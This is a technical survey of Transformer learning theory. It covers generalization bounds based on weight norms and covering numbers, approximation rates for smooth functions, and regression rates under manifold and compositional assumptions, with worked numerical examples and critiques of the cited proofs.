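$$\ln C(r)\le\frac{K^2}{r^2}+\ln(2d),\qquad K=2B_x^3B\sqrt{\ln(2d^2+1)} .$$

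The ln(2d) comes from the outer weights, which need no cover of their own. If the absolute weights that feed one output add up to at most b, then in absolute value this output is at most b times the largest entry of the input. The proof can therefore replace each outer matrix with its limit b and a choice of one coordinate and a sign. The final bound includes the factor B_out, which is the product of these limits and L_σ.

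The last step adds up the covers at all distances, using *Dudley's integral*. For some constant c,

$$\mathrm{Rad}\le c\,\inf_{r_0\ge0}\left(r_0+\int_{r_0}^{B_x}\sqrt{\frac{\ln C(r)}{N}}\,dr\right).$$

The main part of the integrand is K/(r√N), whose integral is a logarithm. With the best r₀, the Rademacher complexity of the head is at most of order

$$B_{\text{out}}\left[\frac{K}{\sqrt N}\left(1+\ln\frac{B_x\sqrt N}{K}\right)+B_x\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2d)}{N}}\right].$$

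With d = 64, N = 100,000 and B, B_x and B_out all equal to 1, this is 0.10 without the unspecified constant. If Q is the identity matrix, B has to be 64. Then K/√N alone is 1.2, which is more than the largest possible output, and getting back to about 0.10 takes 410 million examples.

The limit B has to be chosen before seeing the data. To get a bound that uses the measured norm of a trained model, one can apply the theorem to the limits 1, 2, 4 and so on, dividing the allowed failure probability among them. This adds only a small term to the bound.

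### Input length, heads and depth

Edelman and colleagues limit the (2, 1) norm. A column of a given length can point in infinitely many directions, so there is no finite list of simple matrices to draw from, and their cover depends on the points at which it must hold. For n points of length at most B_x,

$$\ln C_{\text{lin}}(r)\lesssim\frac{B^2B_x^2}{r^2}\,\ln(dn).$$

They cover the linear maps at every token of every training example, so n = NT and the bound on the gap contains √ln(dNT). Trauger and Tewari set out to remove this logarithmic dependence on input length. The 2021 version of *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* had used (2, ∞) norms, which introduced a factor of d² into the covering bound.

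Using the (1, 1) norm removes T from the bound because the corresponding list of simple matrices is finite. Trauger and Tewari also remove T while keeping the (2, 1) norm, by limiting the 1-norm of every token. Each token is then a weighted average of multiples of the d coordinate vectors, so a cover that is accurate at those d points is accurate at every token, and d replaces NT in the logarithm. But a token's 1-norm can be up to √d times its 2-norm.

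Their third cover combines the same token limit with the (1, ∞) norm. Its logarithm is

$$\frac{d\,B^2B_x^2}{r^2}\ln(2d+1).$$

For the 64 × 64 identity matrix, this is 311B_x²/r², against 36,900B_x²/r² with the (1, 1) norm. But if each token is spread evenly over the 64 coordinates, its 1-norm is eight times its Euclidean length, and the advantage shrinks from a factor of 119 to less than 2.

With H heads in one layer, the bound grows in proportion to H. For several layers, Trauger and Tewari adapt Edelman and colleagues' proof, which follows an error in one layer through all later ones. Each later layer multiplies the error by up to

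$$L_\sigma B_OB_V(1+4B_Q),$$

where the three B's limit the spectral norms of the output, value and query-key matrices. If they and L_σ are all 1, the factor is 5. In a model with 12 layers, the last eleven can multiply an error from the first by 5¹¹, or 49 million. The bound on the gap grows in the same proportion, so every additional layer requires 25 times as many examples.

The proof reduces the total size of the cover by covering more finely the matrices whose errors later layers multiply the most. Suppose two matrices have covers of log size 1/r₁² and 1/r₂², later layers multiply their errors by 1 and 8, and the total error may be at most 1. Splitting the error evenly gives a total log size of 4 + 256 = 260, while the best split gives 25 + 100 = 125. This reduction does not change the exponential growth with depth.

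The same bounds apply to predicting a masked word, but Trauger and Tewari's bound then has an extra factor of about the square root of the vocabulary size, which is 224 for 50,000 words.

### Low rank and the logarithm of N

Truong (2024), in *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers*, combines the norm cover with a parameter count. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its outputs. A d × d matrix whose outputs lie in a fixed q-dimensional subspace has only qd free numbers, and its cover at distance r has a logarithm of at most

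$$qd\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{2BB_x}{r}\right).$$

If the subspace can depend on the data, q(2d − q) replaces qd, and the constant inside the logarithm changes. For d = 64 and q = 8, qd is 512 and q(2d − q) is 960, compared with 4,096 free numbers in a full-rank matrix. Trained matrices usually have full rank, but Truong points out that the bound can also apply to a low-rank approximation. Keeping only a matrix's q strongest directions changes its output by at most B_x times the (q + 1)th singular value, which measures the strength of the strongest direction left out.

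The proof uses the smaller of the two covers at each distance. With d = 64, full rank, B = B_x = 1 and an unspecified constant taken to be 1, the norm cover is smaller at distances above 0.02 and the count-based cover is smaller below that. With B = 64, the value needed to include the identity matrix, the count-based cover is smaller at all distances up to 1.2, so limiting the norm does not help.

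The combination also removes the logarithm of N. The norm cover grows so fast at small distances that its integral diverges at zero. Trauger and Tewari must therefore cut it off at an r₀ of order 1/√N, which produces the logarithm. The integral of the parameter-counting cover converges at zero, so Truong gets a rate of 1/√N for a single layer.

The logarithm of the distance at which the two covers cross, which depends on rank and dimension, now replaces the logarithm of N. In the example with B = 1 and N = 100,000, the old logarithm is 4.0 and the new one is 3.2. Truong's formula has another term for small distances. If both formulas had the same constant in front, Truong's would become smaller only at about 800,000 examples. The proof also leaves out the ln(2d) for the choice of coordinate and sign, but restoring it would not change the rate.

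### Offset Rademacher complexity and the 1/N rate

Li and colleagues aim for 1/N by changing the measure of complexity. *Offset Rademacher complexity* subtracts a penalty for large values from the fit to random signs:

$$\mathrm{Rad}_{\text{off}}(\beta)=\mathbb E\left[\sup_g\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(\sigma_i\,g(x_i)-\beta\,g(x_i)^2\Big)\right].$$

For the constant functions g = a, with a between −1 and 1, the ordinary Rademacher complexity is the expected value of |m|, where m is the average of the signs. This is about 0.0025 at N = 100,000. With the penalty, the quantity to maximize is am − βa², which is largest at a = m/(2β), where it equals m²/(4β). Since m² has expected value 1/N, the offset complexity is about 1/(4βN), or 0.0000025 for β = 1 and the same N. It is smaller because a small a gains little from fitting noise, and for a large a the penalty exceeds the gain.

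Li and colleagues apply this to the excess loss g, which is the loss of a predictor minus that of the best one in the class. If g is at most G and the loss has slope at most λ, the empirical risk minimizer satisfies

$$\mathbb E[\text{excess risk}]\le\frac{4G}{N}\big(1+\ln C(r)\big)+8\lambda r+\text{approximation error}.$$

They present the method as needing no explicit condition on the variance of the loss. But the proof uses g² ≤ Gg, which is true only if the excess loss g is never negative. In the coin example, predicting −1 instead of +1 raises the loss by 2 on a positive label and lowers it by 2 on a negative one, so the excess loss is negative on 49.5% of examples. The proof would need a condition on the noise at the step that uses this inequality.

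The norm-based version has a second problem, which is that its theorem takes a logarithm twice. The logarithm of the covering number is γ³/r², where γ depends on the weight limits, but the theorem uses ln(γ³/r²). With the correct term, the best r and the resulting bound are both of order N^(−1/3), so the bound shrinks more slowly than the 1/√N bound it was meant to improve. At N = 100,000, N^(−1/3) is 0.022 and 1/√N is 0.003.

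The rank-based version does not have this problem, because its covering number grows only as a power of 1/r. Li and colleagues take their formula for this number from an earlier version of Truong's paper, and the formula lacks a factor of d that the revised theorem includes. The revised version must be right on this point, since a full-rank d × d matrix has d² free parameters, not d.

The approximation error remains even at a 1/N rate, and tight norm limits can make it large. Suppose tokens have length at most 1 and Q has spectral norm at most 1, so all scores lie between −1 and 1. Among 1,000 tokens, no token can then have an attention weight above e²/(e² + 999), or about 0.7%. If the label depends on one token that the head must single out, a single head with these limits and modest outer weights will predict the label badly at any N.

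Li and colleagues also drop the assumption of bounded inputs. They shrink any input larger than a threshold M and choose M to balance the bias this causes against the complexity term. If large inputs are about as rare as under a Gaussian distribution, M can grow like √ln N, and they state a rate of √(ln N)/N. For heavy tails, where the probability of an input larger than x falls only like x^(−p) with p > 2, the bias falls like M^(2−p). Balancing this bias against a complexity term proportional to M/N gives their rate of N^(−(p−2)/(p−1)), which is N^(−1/2) for p = 3. These rates also depend on the doubtful step about negative excess loss.

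| | Limits on weights | Limits on inputs | Explicit dependence on T | Growth with depth | Rate in N | Error bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | (2, 1) and spectral norms | length of each token | √ln(dNT) | exponential | ln N/√N, times the factor with T | generalization gap |
| Trauger and Tewari | (1, 1), (2, 1) or (1, ∞) norms, and spectral norms for several layers | length or 1-norm of each token | none | exponential | ln N/√N | generalization gap |
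| Truong | (2, 1) norm and rank | 1-norm of each token | none | one layer only | 1/√N | generalization gap |
| Li and colleagues, norms | (1, 1) norm | spectral norm of the whole input, length of x₀ | none | exponential | 1/N stated, N^(−1/3) after correction | excess risk, including approximation error |
| Li and colleagues, ranks | spectral norm and rank | spectral norm of the whole input, length of x₀ | none | about L² | ln N/N | excess risk, including approximation error |

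### Where input length can hide

A bound without T in its formula can still grow with T if the norms do. If a head must put 90% of its attention on one token, that token's score must exceed the others by ln(0.9 × 999/0.1) = 9.1 among 1,000 tokens and by 16.0 among a million. When the tokens have length at most 1, the spectral norm of Q must be at least half this gap, so the smallest possible norm is 76% larger for a million tokens than for 1,000.

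The single-head bound is proportional to B up to a logarithm, so this hidden growth can be larger than what Trauger and Tewari removed. For d = 64 and N = 100,000, the factor √ln(dNT) rises by only 14% over the same range. The bound of Edelman and colleagues contains both effects. For functions that depend on only s of the T tokens, they use query weights with a norm of order ln(Ts).

Other tasks need larger weights. If all attention scores lie between −1 and 1, no token has an attention weight above e²/T, so changing one token moves the weighted average by an amount of order 1/T. The outer weights must therefore grow in proportion to T to decide, with a fixed margin between the two answers, which of two symbols forms the majority of all T tokens.

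Bounds can also depend on sequence length through the inputs. Li and colleagues limit the spectral norm of the matrix of all tokens, which is √T for T copies of one token of norm 1. Their single-layer constant is proportional to this limit, so it can be about 32 times larger for 1,000 tokens than for one. This dependence could be avoided, since the norm of an average of tokens never exceeds the largest token norm. Learned positional encodings are a more serious problem because each new position adds parameters. Edelman and colleagues note that the dependence on T may then become linear.

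The description "independent of sequence length" is therefore accurate for a class with fixed norm limits. Whether those limits can stay fixed as inputs get longer depends on the task and on training.

Trauger and Tewari tested this in a simulation. Each input was a string of zeros and ones, and the label was the majority among nine fixed positions. They trained one attention layer with two heads and d = 64 on 300 examples, using string lengths from 20 to 200 in steps of 20. They did five runs per length, each with new data and 200,000 passes through the training set, and used a validation set of 10,000 examples. For each length they plotted the largest gap in cross-entropy loss, the largest sum of absolute weights and the best accuracy, measuring the gap and accuracy at each run's best epoch. Neither the gap nor the weights showed a trend as the strings got longer, and accuracy levelled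 off.

The result is consistent with their theorem but can't distinguish it from the older one. Over this range of lengths, √ln(dNT) rises by only 9%, which would be hard to see in the worst of five runs. Trauger and Tewari drew no error bars because they thought these would clutter the figures. Growth in the weights would also be hard to see. To give 90% of its attention to the nine relevant positions, in equal shares, a head needs a score difference of 2.4 at length 20 and 5.3 at length 200. Growth of that size in one query-key matrix could easily go unnoticed in the sum over all weights. The task also favours the assumption of fixed norms, because the number of relevant positions stays at nine. A majority over all positions would have tested that assumption much harder.

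## How closely a Transformer of a given size can match a smooth function

Approximation theory studies the smallest architecture that can approximate every target function in a given set to within an accuracy ε. The weights are chosen for each target with knowledge of that function, so no training data is involved.

Yun and colleagues proved the first *universal approximation* theorem for Transformers in 2020. They showed that Transformers of fixed width can match any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one wants, on average over the inputs, if they have enough blocks. Kajitsuka and Sato later showed that a single attention layer is enough if the feed-forward layers can grow. Neither theorem gives the size needed for a given ε. With ordinary activation functions, no single size could work for all continuous functions, because these can oscillate arbitrarily fast. Finding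 a sufficient size therefore requires a limit on how fast the target function changes.

### Hölder smoothness

For s between 0 and 1, a function has Hölder smoothness s if, for some constant C and all inputs x and y,

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le C\,\|x-y\|^{s}.$$

On the interval from 0 to 1, the function √x has s = 1/2 with C = 1. It can't have a larger s because it rises too steeply near 0, going from 0 to 0.1, for example, as x goes from 0 to 0.01. Any function with slope at most 1 has s = 1. For s above 1, the condition applies to the derivatives. Let r be the largest whole number below s. The function f must have bounded derivatives up to order r, and those of order r must satisfy the inequality with exponent s − r. For example, x^(3/2) has the derivative 1.5√x, so its smoothness is 3/2.

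The exponent D/s comes from counting cells. Dividing the D-dimensional unit cube into cells of width h and storing one value per cell gives an error of order h^s. An error of ε therefore requires h of order ε^(1/s), or about ε^(−D/s) cells. With D = 6 and ε = 0.1, this is a million cells for s = 1 and 10¹² for s = 1/2. For s = 2 it is a thousand, but each cell has to hold a small polynomial instead of a constant. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, recall that classical approximation by polynomials or finite elements needs the same order of parameters. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens with 64 numbers each, D is 64,000 and the count for s = 1 and ε = 0.1 is 10^64,000, so smoothness alone is far too weak an assumption for inputs of that size.

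### Attention as a weighted average of stored values

Shi and Liao (2026), in *Learning Theory of Transformers*, let attention do the approximating. They spread anchor points c₁, …, c_P over the cube, store the target's value at each, and predict with

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\beta_i(x)\,f(c_i),\qquad \beta_i(x)=\frac{\exp(-M\|x-c_i\|^2)}{\sum_{k}\exp(-M\|x-c_k\|^2)} .$$

The weights β are positive and add up to 1 at every x, which makes them a *partition of unity*. A larger M concentrates them on the anchors nearest x.

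For f(x) = √x, with anchors at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and M = 100, the squared distances from x = 0.36 to the first three anchors are 0.0676, 0.0036 and 0.0196. Their weights are 0.001, 0.831 and 0.168, and the other two weights are practically zero. The stored values at the first three anchors are 0.316, 0.548 and 0.707, so the prediction is 0.574, while the true value is 0.6. The prediction is much worse at x = 0, where nearly all the weight goes to the anchor at 0.1 and the result is 0.316 instead of 0. With twenty evenly spaced anchors and M = 1,600, the error at 0 falls to 0.158. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many anchors, which matches the rate ε^(−D/s) for s = 1/2 and D = 1.

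These weights are exactly what softmax attention can produce. In the expansion

$$-M\|x-c_i\|^2=-M\|x\|^2+2M\,c_i\cdot x-M\|c_i\|^2,$$

the first term is the same for every anchor, so it cancels in the softmax. What remains is linear in x apart from a constant. In the example, the scores of the five anchors are 6.2, 12.6, 11, 1.4 and −16.2, and their softmax gives the same weights as before.

The proof of the error bound splits the anchors by their distance from x. Suppose every x has an anchor within r. The values at anchors within 2r of x differ from f(x) by at most C(2r)^s, and r is chosen so that these anchors contribute at most ε/2 to the error. Any anchor further away has a weight below e^(−3Mr²), because its squared distance from x exceeds that of the nearest anchor by more than 3r². There are finitely many of these far anchors and f is bounded, so an M of order ε^(−2/s) ln(1/ε) makes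 their total contribution less than ε/2, which brings the total error below ε.

The Transformer that does this has two blocks. It receives the whole input in its first token, and the other P − 1 tokens are padding. The first block has P + 2 heads, whose weights hold the anchors and the stored values. This block writes one score and one value into each token. A single head in the second block then takes the softmax of the scores and averages the values. For s ≤ 1, Shi and Liao prove that order ε^(−D/s) parameters give an error of at most ε at every point of the cube.

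The explicit constants are enormous. For D = 6, C = 1, s = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula allows up to 5.7 × 10¹⁵ parameters, while the simple count gives a million. The largest weight can grow like ε^(−2D/s) ln(1/ε), which is above 10¹² here even without its constant. The weights can get this large because the positional encodings place the tokens at equal angles around a circle. With 1,000 tokens, the dot product of a token's encoding with itself is 1, and with its neighbour's it is 0.99998. An attention head that has to pick out one token must magnify that difference, which shrinks like 1/P² as the number of tokens P grows.

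A smoother target doesn't help this construction. For the straight line f(x) = x, the approximation with five anchors is still off by 0.1 at x = 0, and the error there falls only in proportion to the spacing between anchors.

Shi and Liao also looked for such weights in a trained model. They fitted a two-block Transformer with 128 tokens to eight piecewise linear functions on a circle, using 1,024 noiseless examples. After training, 25 tokens had noticeable attention weights, many of them bell-shaped bumps around different parts of the circle. The training loss had no term favoring these bumps, but the architecture made them likely because the second block had no residual connection and could output only an attention-weighted average. The experiment was also limited to a circle, which has only one dimension. It gives some evidence that training can find these weights, but little that language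 models use them.

### Attention as a way to gather the tokens

In Lai and Sun's construction, attention only moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward layers do nearly all the approximation. This lets them cover every s above 0. For each cell, they store a Taylor polynomial as the target's value and derivatives up to order r at a grid point.

For f(x) = x² and a grid with spacing 0.2, the input x = 0.36 belongs to the grid point 0.2. The stored value there is 0.04, which is off by 0.090. Adding the stored slope (0.4) times the distance from the grid point (0.16) gives 0.104, which is off by 0.026. Making the grid ten times finer reduces the largest error over the interval from 0.36 to 0.04 with values alone, and from 0.04 to 0.0004 when slopes are added.

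A first feed-forward part rounds every coordinate down to the grid. Each token holds only its own d coordinates, but the right polynomial depends on the cell, which is determined by all D. T attention layers therefore combine the rounded coordinates into a code for the whole cell, and the last feed-forward part uses order ε^(−D/s) units to turn the code into the polynomial's stored coefficients. An attention layer also copies all D coordinates into each token, and feed-forward layers compute the powers in the polynomial by multiplication. ReLU networks can only multiply approximately, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per layer, so the last feed-forward part has a depth of order ln(1/ε).

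The number of attention parameters does not depend on ε, and the feed-forward layers have on the order of ε^(−D/s) parameters. Longer inputs need a deeper network.

A ReLU network is continuous, so it can only approximate rounding by a staircase with steep ramps instead of jumps, and its output can be very wrong for inputs on a ramp. If only the average error matters, Lai and Sun make the ramps narrow enough to ignore. For a guarantee at every point, they run three copies of the network for each coordinate, with the input shifted by −δ, 0 and δ, and take the middle output, since at most one of the three can be on a ramp. The copies multiply across coordinates, so D = 6 requires 3⁶ = 729. With s = 2, each cell has seven coefficients, so the first attention layer needs 7 × 729 = 5,103 heads.

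The attention weights stay of order ln(1/ε), but the limit on the feed-forward weights grows like 1/ε to the power (6D + 2)/s or 1/(s − r), whichever is larger. For D = 6, s = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 10³⁸ before multiplying by a constant that grows with T, while the largest number in the usual 32-bit floating-point format is about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

For s ≤ 1, *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* uses attention only to average the tokens, and two blocks with order ε^(−D/s) parameters are enough for any target if the error is measured on average. The average can preserve the whole input if each token's digits occupy different decimal places. For example, if two tokens hold 0.37 and 0.82, feed-forward layers can spread the digits out to give 0.3070 and 0.0802. Twice the average of these is 0.3872, which contains the digits of both original numbers.

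So the two uses of attention lead to the same exponent, and we can't infer from the parameter count which one a real model resembles. An ordinary feed-forward network that takes all D numbers as input at once also needs order ε^(−D/s) parameters at fixed depth. These theorems therefore give attention no advantage when all we know about the target is how smooth it is.

### How many parameters are necessary

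One can't do much better, as a count of possible targets shows. Ten tent-shaped bumps, each 0.1 wide and 0.05 high, fit side by side on the interval from 0 to 1. Each can point up or down, which gives 2¹⁰ targets with slope at most 1. A model with error below 0.05 everywhere must have the right sign at all ten peaks, so each target needs a different model. In six dimensions a million bumps fit, and giving each of the 2^1,000,000 targets its own model takes at least a million bits, or 62,500 weights at 16 bits each.

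The argument applies to any computer program, and Mao and Xu state it in general form. The smallest worst-case error that m bits allow, called the *metric entropy*, is the distance at which the covering number of the set of targets is 2^m. For functions with s square-integrable derivatives, accuracy ε takes on the order of ε^(−D/s) bits, even when accuracy is measured only by mean squared error. The covering bound in Shi and Liao's regression proof shows that on the order of ln(1/ε) bits per weight are enough for their network, so its total exceeds the minimum by only a logarithmic factor.

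For weights of unlimited precision, He and colleagues use the VC dimension instead of a bit count. They consider softmax Transformers with L blocks of fixed width and s ≤ 1. An architecture that can match all the tent targets can label the peaks in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least of order ε^(−D/s). On the other side, a classical theorem limits the VC dimension of a model with W parameters and t operations, including exponentials, to

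$$t^2\,W\big(W+19\log_2(9W)\big).$$

At fixed width, both t and W are proportional to L, so the limit is of order L⁴. Hence L must be at least of order ε^(−D/(4s)). He and colleagues also construct a sufficiently accurate Transformer with order ε^(−D/s) blocks. For D = 6, s = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two bounds are 32 and 1,000,000 blocks, ignoring constants. The bounds also use different measures of error, since the argument with the peaks needs a small error at every point, while the construction guarantees only a small root-mean-square error.

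He and colleagues attribute the gap to both bounds. The fixed-width feed-forward networks inside the Transformer already have a VC dimension of order L², so this method could at best prove that order ε^(−D/(2s)) blocks are necessary, which would be 1,000 blocks in the example.

There is good reason to think this is the right exponent. Mao and Xu cite a theorem that deep ReLU networks of width 25D + 31 reach root-mean-square error ε with order ε^(−D/(2s)) layers. Lai and Sun prove that a Transformer can reproduce any ReLU network on the full input after one attention layer has gathered the tokens. Together these results imply that a Transformer can reach the same accuracy with order ε^(−D/(2s)) parameters, at least for whole-number s. For hard attention, the VC bound of Yang and colleagues is of order L² log L at fixed width, which would give a matching lower bound up to logarithms. For softmax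 attention, the question stays open until someone improves the L⁴ bound.

Using fewer weights does not reduce the number of bits the model needs. If order ε^(−D/(2s)) weights have to hold order ε^(−D/s) bits, each must hold order ε^(−D/(2s)) bits on average. The construction by He and colleagues needs far more precision than this. Its single active attention layer gives every token a code that depends on the whole input. With M grid points per coordinate, the proof's lower bound on the distance between codes shrinks roughly like exp(−T⁶M^(4D+1)). For three tokens (T = 3), D = 6 and M = 10, T⁶M^(4D+1) exceeds 10²⁷.

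### Activations that remove D from the exponent

Other activation functions can push this exchange of parameters for precision to an extreme. Mao and Xu give the example

$$f(x)=\theta_1\cos\big(\theta_2\cos(\lfloor\theta_3x\rfloor)\big),$$

where ⌊z⌋ is the largest whole number not above z. With only three parameters, it can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1. The floor function cuts the interval into numbered cells, and the inner cosine gives each cell an irregular number. As θ₂ grows, the outer cosine runs through practically every possible list of values for the cells. If the value in each of ten cells comes out right one time in ten, a good θ₂ turns up about once in 10¹⁰ tries. For a thousand cells it is once in 10^1,000, so θ₂ needs about a thousand digits.

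*Transformers Can Overcome the Curse of Dimensionality* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) builds Transformers on a similar principle for s ≤ 1, using one softmax attention layer with one head. A first feed-forward part takes K binary digits of each coordinate and writes them into separate places of a base-3 number. Attention adds up the numbers from all tokens, and a second feed-forward part looks up the target's value for the resulting code. With ReLU and floor functions, the width is of order ε^(−2/s) ln(1/ε), so the exponent no longer depends on D. If some units may also use a function such as the sine, the second part needs only three layers of width 3d at any accuracy, and only the depth of the first part grows, like ln(1/ε).

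In this construction, the size of the numbers still depends on D. The codes are whole numbers up to about 3^(DK), where K is about log₂(1/ε)/s. For D = 6, s = 1 and ε = 0.005, K is 8 and the codes reach 8 × 10²², while 64-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent every whole number only up to about 9 × 10¹⁵. The weights need even more precision. By the argument with the tents, any model this accurate needs at least 10¹² bits in total. For three tokens of two numbers each, the version with sine units has fewer than 10,000 weights, so each must hold more than 100 million bits on average.

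The title's claim to overcome the curse of dimensionality therefore holds for the number of parameters but not for the memory needed to store them. The claim also does not extend to learning from examples, because the minimax rate applies regardless of which activation functions are used.

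## How fast a Transformer learns one function from examples

Since about ε^(−D/s) parameters are enough for an error of ε, W parameters give a squared approximation error of order W^(−2s/D). The estimation error is of order W/N. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess risk over the best function of all is therefore at most

$$W^{-2s/D}+\frac{W}{N}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

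$$\frac{2s}{D}\,W^{-2s/D-1}=\frac1N,\qquad\text{so}\qquad W=\left(\frac{2sN}{D}\right)^{D/(2s+D)} .$$

The factor 2s/D doesn't depend on N, so the best W is of order N^(D/(2s+D)). At this size both terms are of order N^(−2s/(2s+D)).

With D = 6, s = 1 and N = 100,000, the sum is 0.22 for 100 parameters, 0.11 for 5,600 and 0.53 for 50,000. Its minimum is 0.10, at about 2,500 parameters. With ten times as many examples, the minimum occurs at 5.6 times as many parameters, and the bound is only 1.8 times smaller.

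The best W depends on s, which nobody knows in practice. One can train models of several sizes and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out examples. This selection step adds only a small term to the bound.

### Lai and Sun's regression theorem

Lai and Sun turn this calculation into a theorem. The inputs consist of D numbers between 0 and 1 and come independently from any distribution. Each label is f₀(x) plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², and f₀ has Hölder smoothness s, which can be any positive number. The class contains softmax Transformers with

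- T attention layers, whose number and size of heads do not grow with N,
- feed-forward parts with a depth of order ln N and order N^(D/(2s+D)) parameters,
- attention weights of at most order ln N, and feed-forward weights of at most a fixed power of N,
- outputs cut off at ±B, where B is the Hölder norm of f₀, which limits its values, its derivatives and its Hölder constant.

With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−N^(D/(2s+D))), the empirical risk minimizer f̂ then satisfies

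$$\mathbb E_x\big(\hat f(x)-f_0(x)\big)^2\;\le\;c\,N^{-2s/(2s+D)}(\ln N)^2,$$

where c does not depend on N.

The confidence level is no obstacle. In the example with D = 6, the probability of failure is at most 2e^(−5,623). The constants are a much bigger problem. One of the terms in the proof is

$$\Big(\tfrac{896}{3}B^2+2^{17}\sigma^2+20\Big)N^{-2s/(2s+D)} .$$

For B = 1 and σ = 0.1, the bracket is about 1,630, so with D = 6 and s = 1 this term alone stays above 1 until N reaches 7 × 10¹². A predictor that always outputs 0 has an excess risk of at most 1 on such a target. The learner also has to be given B in advance. At N = 100,000, the limit on the feed-forward weights is about 6 × 10²³, ignoring constants.

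The exponent, however, is the best possible, as Stone proved in 1982. To see why, we can split the cube into cells of width h and give the target a bump of height h^s in each cell, pointing up or down. A cell contains about Nh^D examples, so with noise of variance 1 the average of its labels has a standard error of about 1/√(Nh^D). If the standard error is as large as h^s, no method can reliably tell which way the bump points. The two quantities are equal when h = N^(−1/(2s+D)), and the squared error is then of order h^(2s) = N^(−2s/(2s+D)).

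In the running example, h is 0.24 and there are about 5,600 cells with 18 examples each. The average of 18 labels has a standard error of 0.24, the same as the height of a bump. The number of parameters that balances the two error terms equals the number of cells, so the model has about one parameter for each barely detectable bump.

### What the exponent costs in data

To halve N^(−2s/(2s+D)), one has to multiply N by

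$$2^{(2s+D)/(2s)} .$$

For s = 1 and D = 5 this is 2^3.5, or about 11. For D = 100 it is 2⁵¹, or 2.3 × 10¹⁵, and the rate is N^(−1/51), which is still 0.58 for a trillion examples. Greater smoothness helps, because the rate depends only on s/D. A target in 100 dimensions with s = 20 has the same rate as one in five dimensions with s = 1. But few people would assume that a label has twenty bounded derivatives in every pixel or word coordinate.

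No method can avoid this slowdown, so any useful rate for inputs of realistic size requires a further assumption about the inputs or the target.

### Inputs on or near a low-dimensional surface

Photographs of one object on a turntable contain thousands of numbers each, but only the angle changes, so they lie on a curve. More generally, inputs may lie on a *manifold*, a smooth curved surface with D₀ degrees of freedom inside the D-dimensional space. D₀ is the intrinsic dimension. Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, prove that for inputs exactly on such a surface and s ≤ 1, the expected excess risk of the empirical risk minimizer is at most of order

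$$D\,D_0^2\,N^{-2s/(2s+D_0)},$$

up to logarithms and a factor for the number of patches needed to cover the surface. Their network covers the surface with nearly flat patches, finds the patch that contains x, and approximates the target there as a function of only D₀ coordinates. The surface must have positive *reach*, the smallest distance at which a point can have two nearest points on the surface. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally close to every point on it.

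The labels in this theorem are noiseless, which makes the problem easier than the noisy one to which Stone's rate applies. Here, if D₀ is at least 3, copying the label of the nearest training input gives an excess risk of order N^(−2s/D₀). For D₀ = 5, s = 1 and N = 100,000, N^(−2s/D₀) is 0.010, while N^(−2s/(2s+D₀)) is 0.037. The theorem's exponent is therefore not optimal for noiseless labels, though it would be for noisy ones. The same approximation and covering bounds give the noisy case through the oracle inequality.

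Shi and Liao's construction, which averages values stored at anchor points, carries over to surfaces with little change because the anchors can lie on the surface. Shi and Liao get the same exponent with ordinary softmax attention and two blocks, whereas Havrilla and Liao replace softmax with a ReLU.

Havrilla and Liao cite estimates that the intrinsic dimension D₀ is about 20 for the image datasets CIFAR-100 and CelebA and about 40 for ImageNet. These are far below the number of pixels, but still high enough that the bound shrinks slowly. With s = 1, halving the bound takes about 2,000 times as much data for D₀ = 20 and 2 million times as much for D₀ = 40. A CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 numbers, so the factor DD₀² in front of the bound is 1.2 million. With all other constants set to 1, the bound falls below 1 only at about 10⁶⁷ examples.

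The assumption that inputs lie on the surface also fails when they contain even a little noise, as Takakura and Suzuki (2023) point out in *Approximation and Estimation Ability of Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Functions*. Independent noise in every pixel, for example, pushes images off the surface in all directions. In *Transformers for Learning on Noisy and Task-Level Manifolds*, Shen, Havrilla and colleagues (2025) therefore allow inputs anywhere in a tube around the surface, and assume that the label depends only on the nearest point of the surface. If the surface is the unit circle, the tube could contain all points at distances between 0.5 and 1.5 from the centre, and the label would depend only on the angle.

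The exponent stays the same, because the network can ignore the directions in which the label doesn't change. Its averaging weights come from regions around the anchor points that are narrow along the surface and long in the directions that lead away from it. The bound is of order

$$D^2D_0^3\,N^{-2s/(2s+D_0)},$$

again for s ≤ 1, exact labels and ReLU attention. The polynomial in front looks harmless, but the notation leaves out a constant that depends on D₀. The proof allows the number of anchors to grow in proportion to 3^(D₀)·D₀^(D₀/2), which for D₀ = 20 is 4 × 10²².

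This is more plausible, but it allows only limited noise, because the tube must be narrower than the reach. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 3,072 pixel values moves an image by about 5.5, so the reach must exceed 5.5, and two separate sheets of the surface must be more than 11 apart. For comparison, a completely black image and a completely white one are 55 apart.

### Targets made of simple parts

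One can assume that the target combines many functions of a few variables each, instead of restricting the inputs. Gurevych, Kohler and Şahin (2021) make this assumption for classification with labels 0 and 1 in *On the rate of convergence of a classifier based on a Transformer*. Let m(x) be the probability of label 1 for input x. In their *hierarchical composition model*, m is a function of K intermediate quantities, each a function of K further quantities, and so on down to single coordinates of the input. K and the smoothness s can differ between functions.

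Their result is an expected excess misclassification rate, over the best classifier of all, of at most

$$c\,(\ln N)^3\,\max_{(s,K)}N^{-s/(2s+K)} .$$

The maximum runs over the component functions, so the hardest component sets the rate and the exponent does not depend on the input dimension D. If 1,024 numbers combine in pairs over ten levels and every component function has s = 1, the exponent is 1/4, compared with 1/1,026 without this structure.

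The exponent is half that of regression because the classifier estimates m by least squares and predicts 1 when the estimate is at least 1/2. If m(x) is 0.6 and the estimate is 0.45, the classifier predicts the wrong label and its error probability at x rises from 0.4 to 0.6. In general, this increase is at most twice the estimation error, which is 0.15 here. The excess misclassification is therefore at most of the order of the root-mean-square error, which is bounded by the square root of the regression bound.

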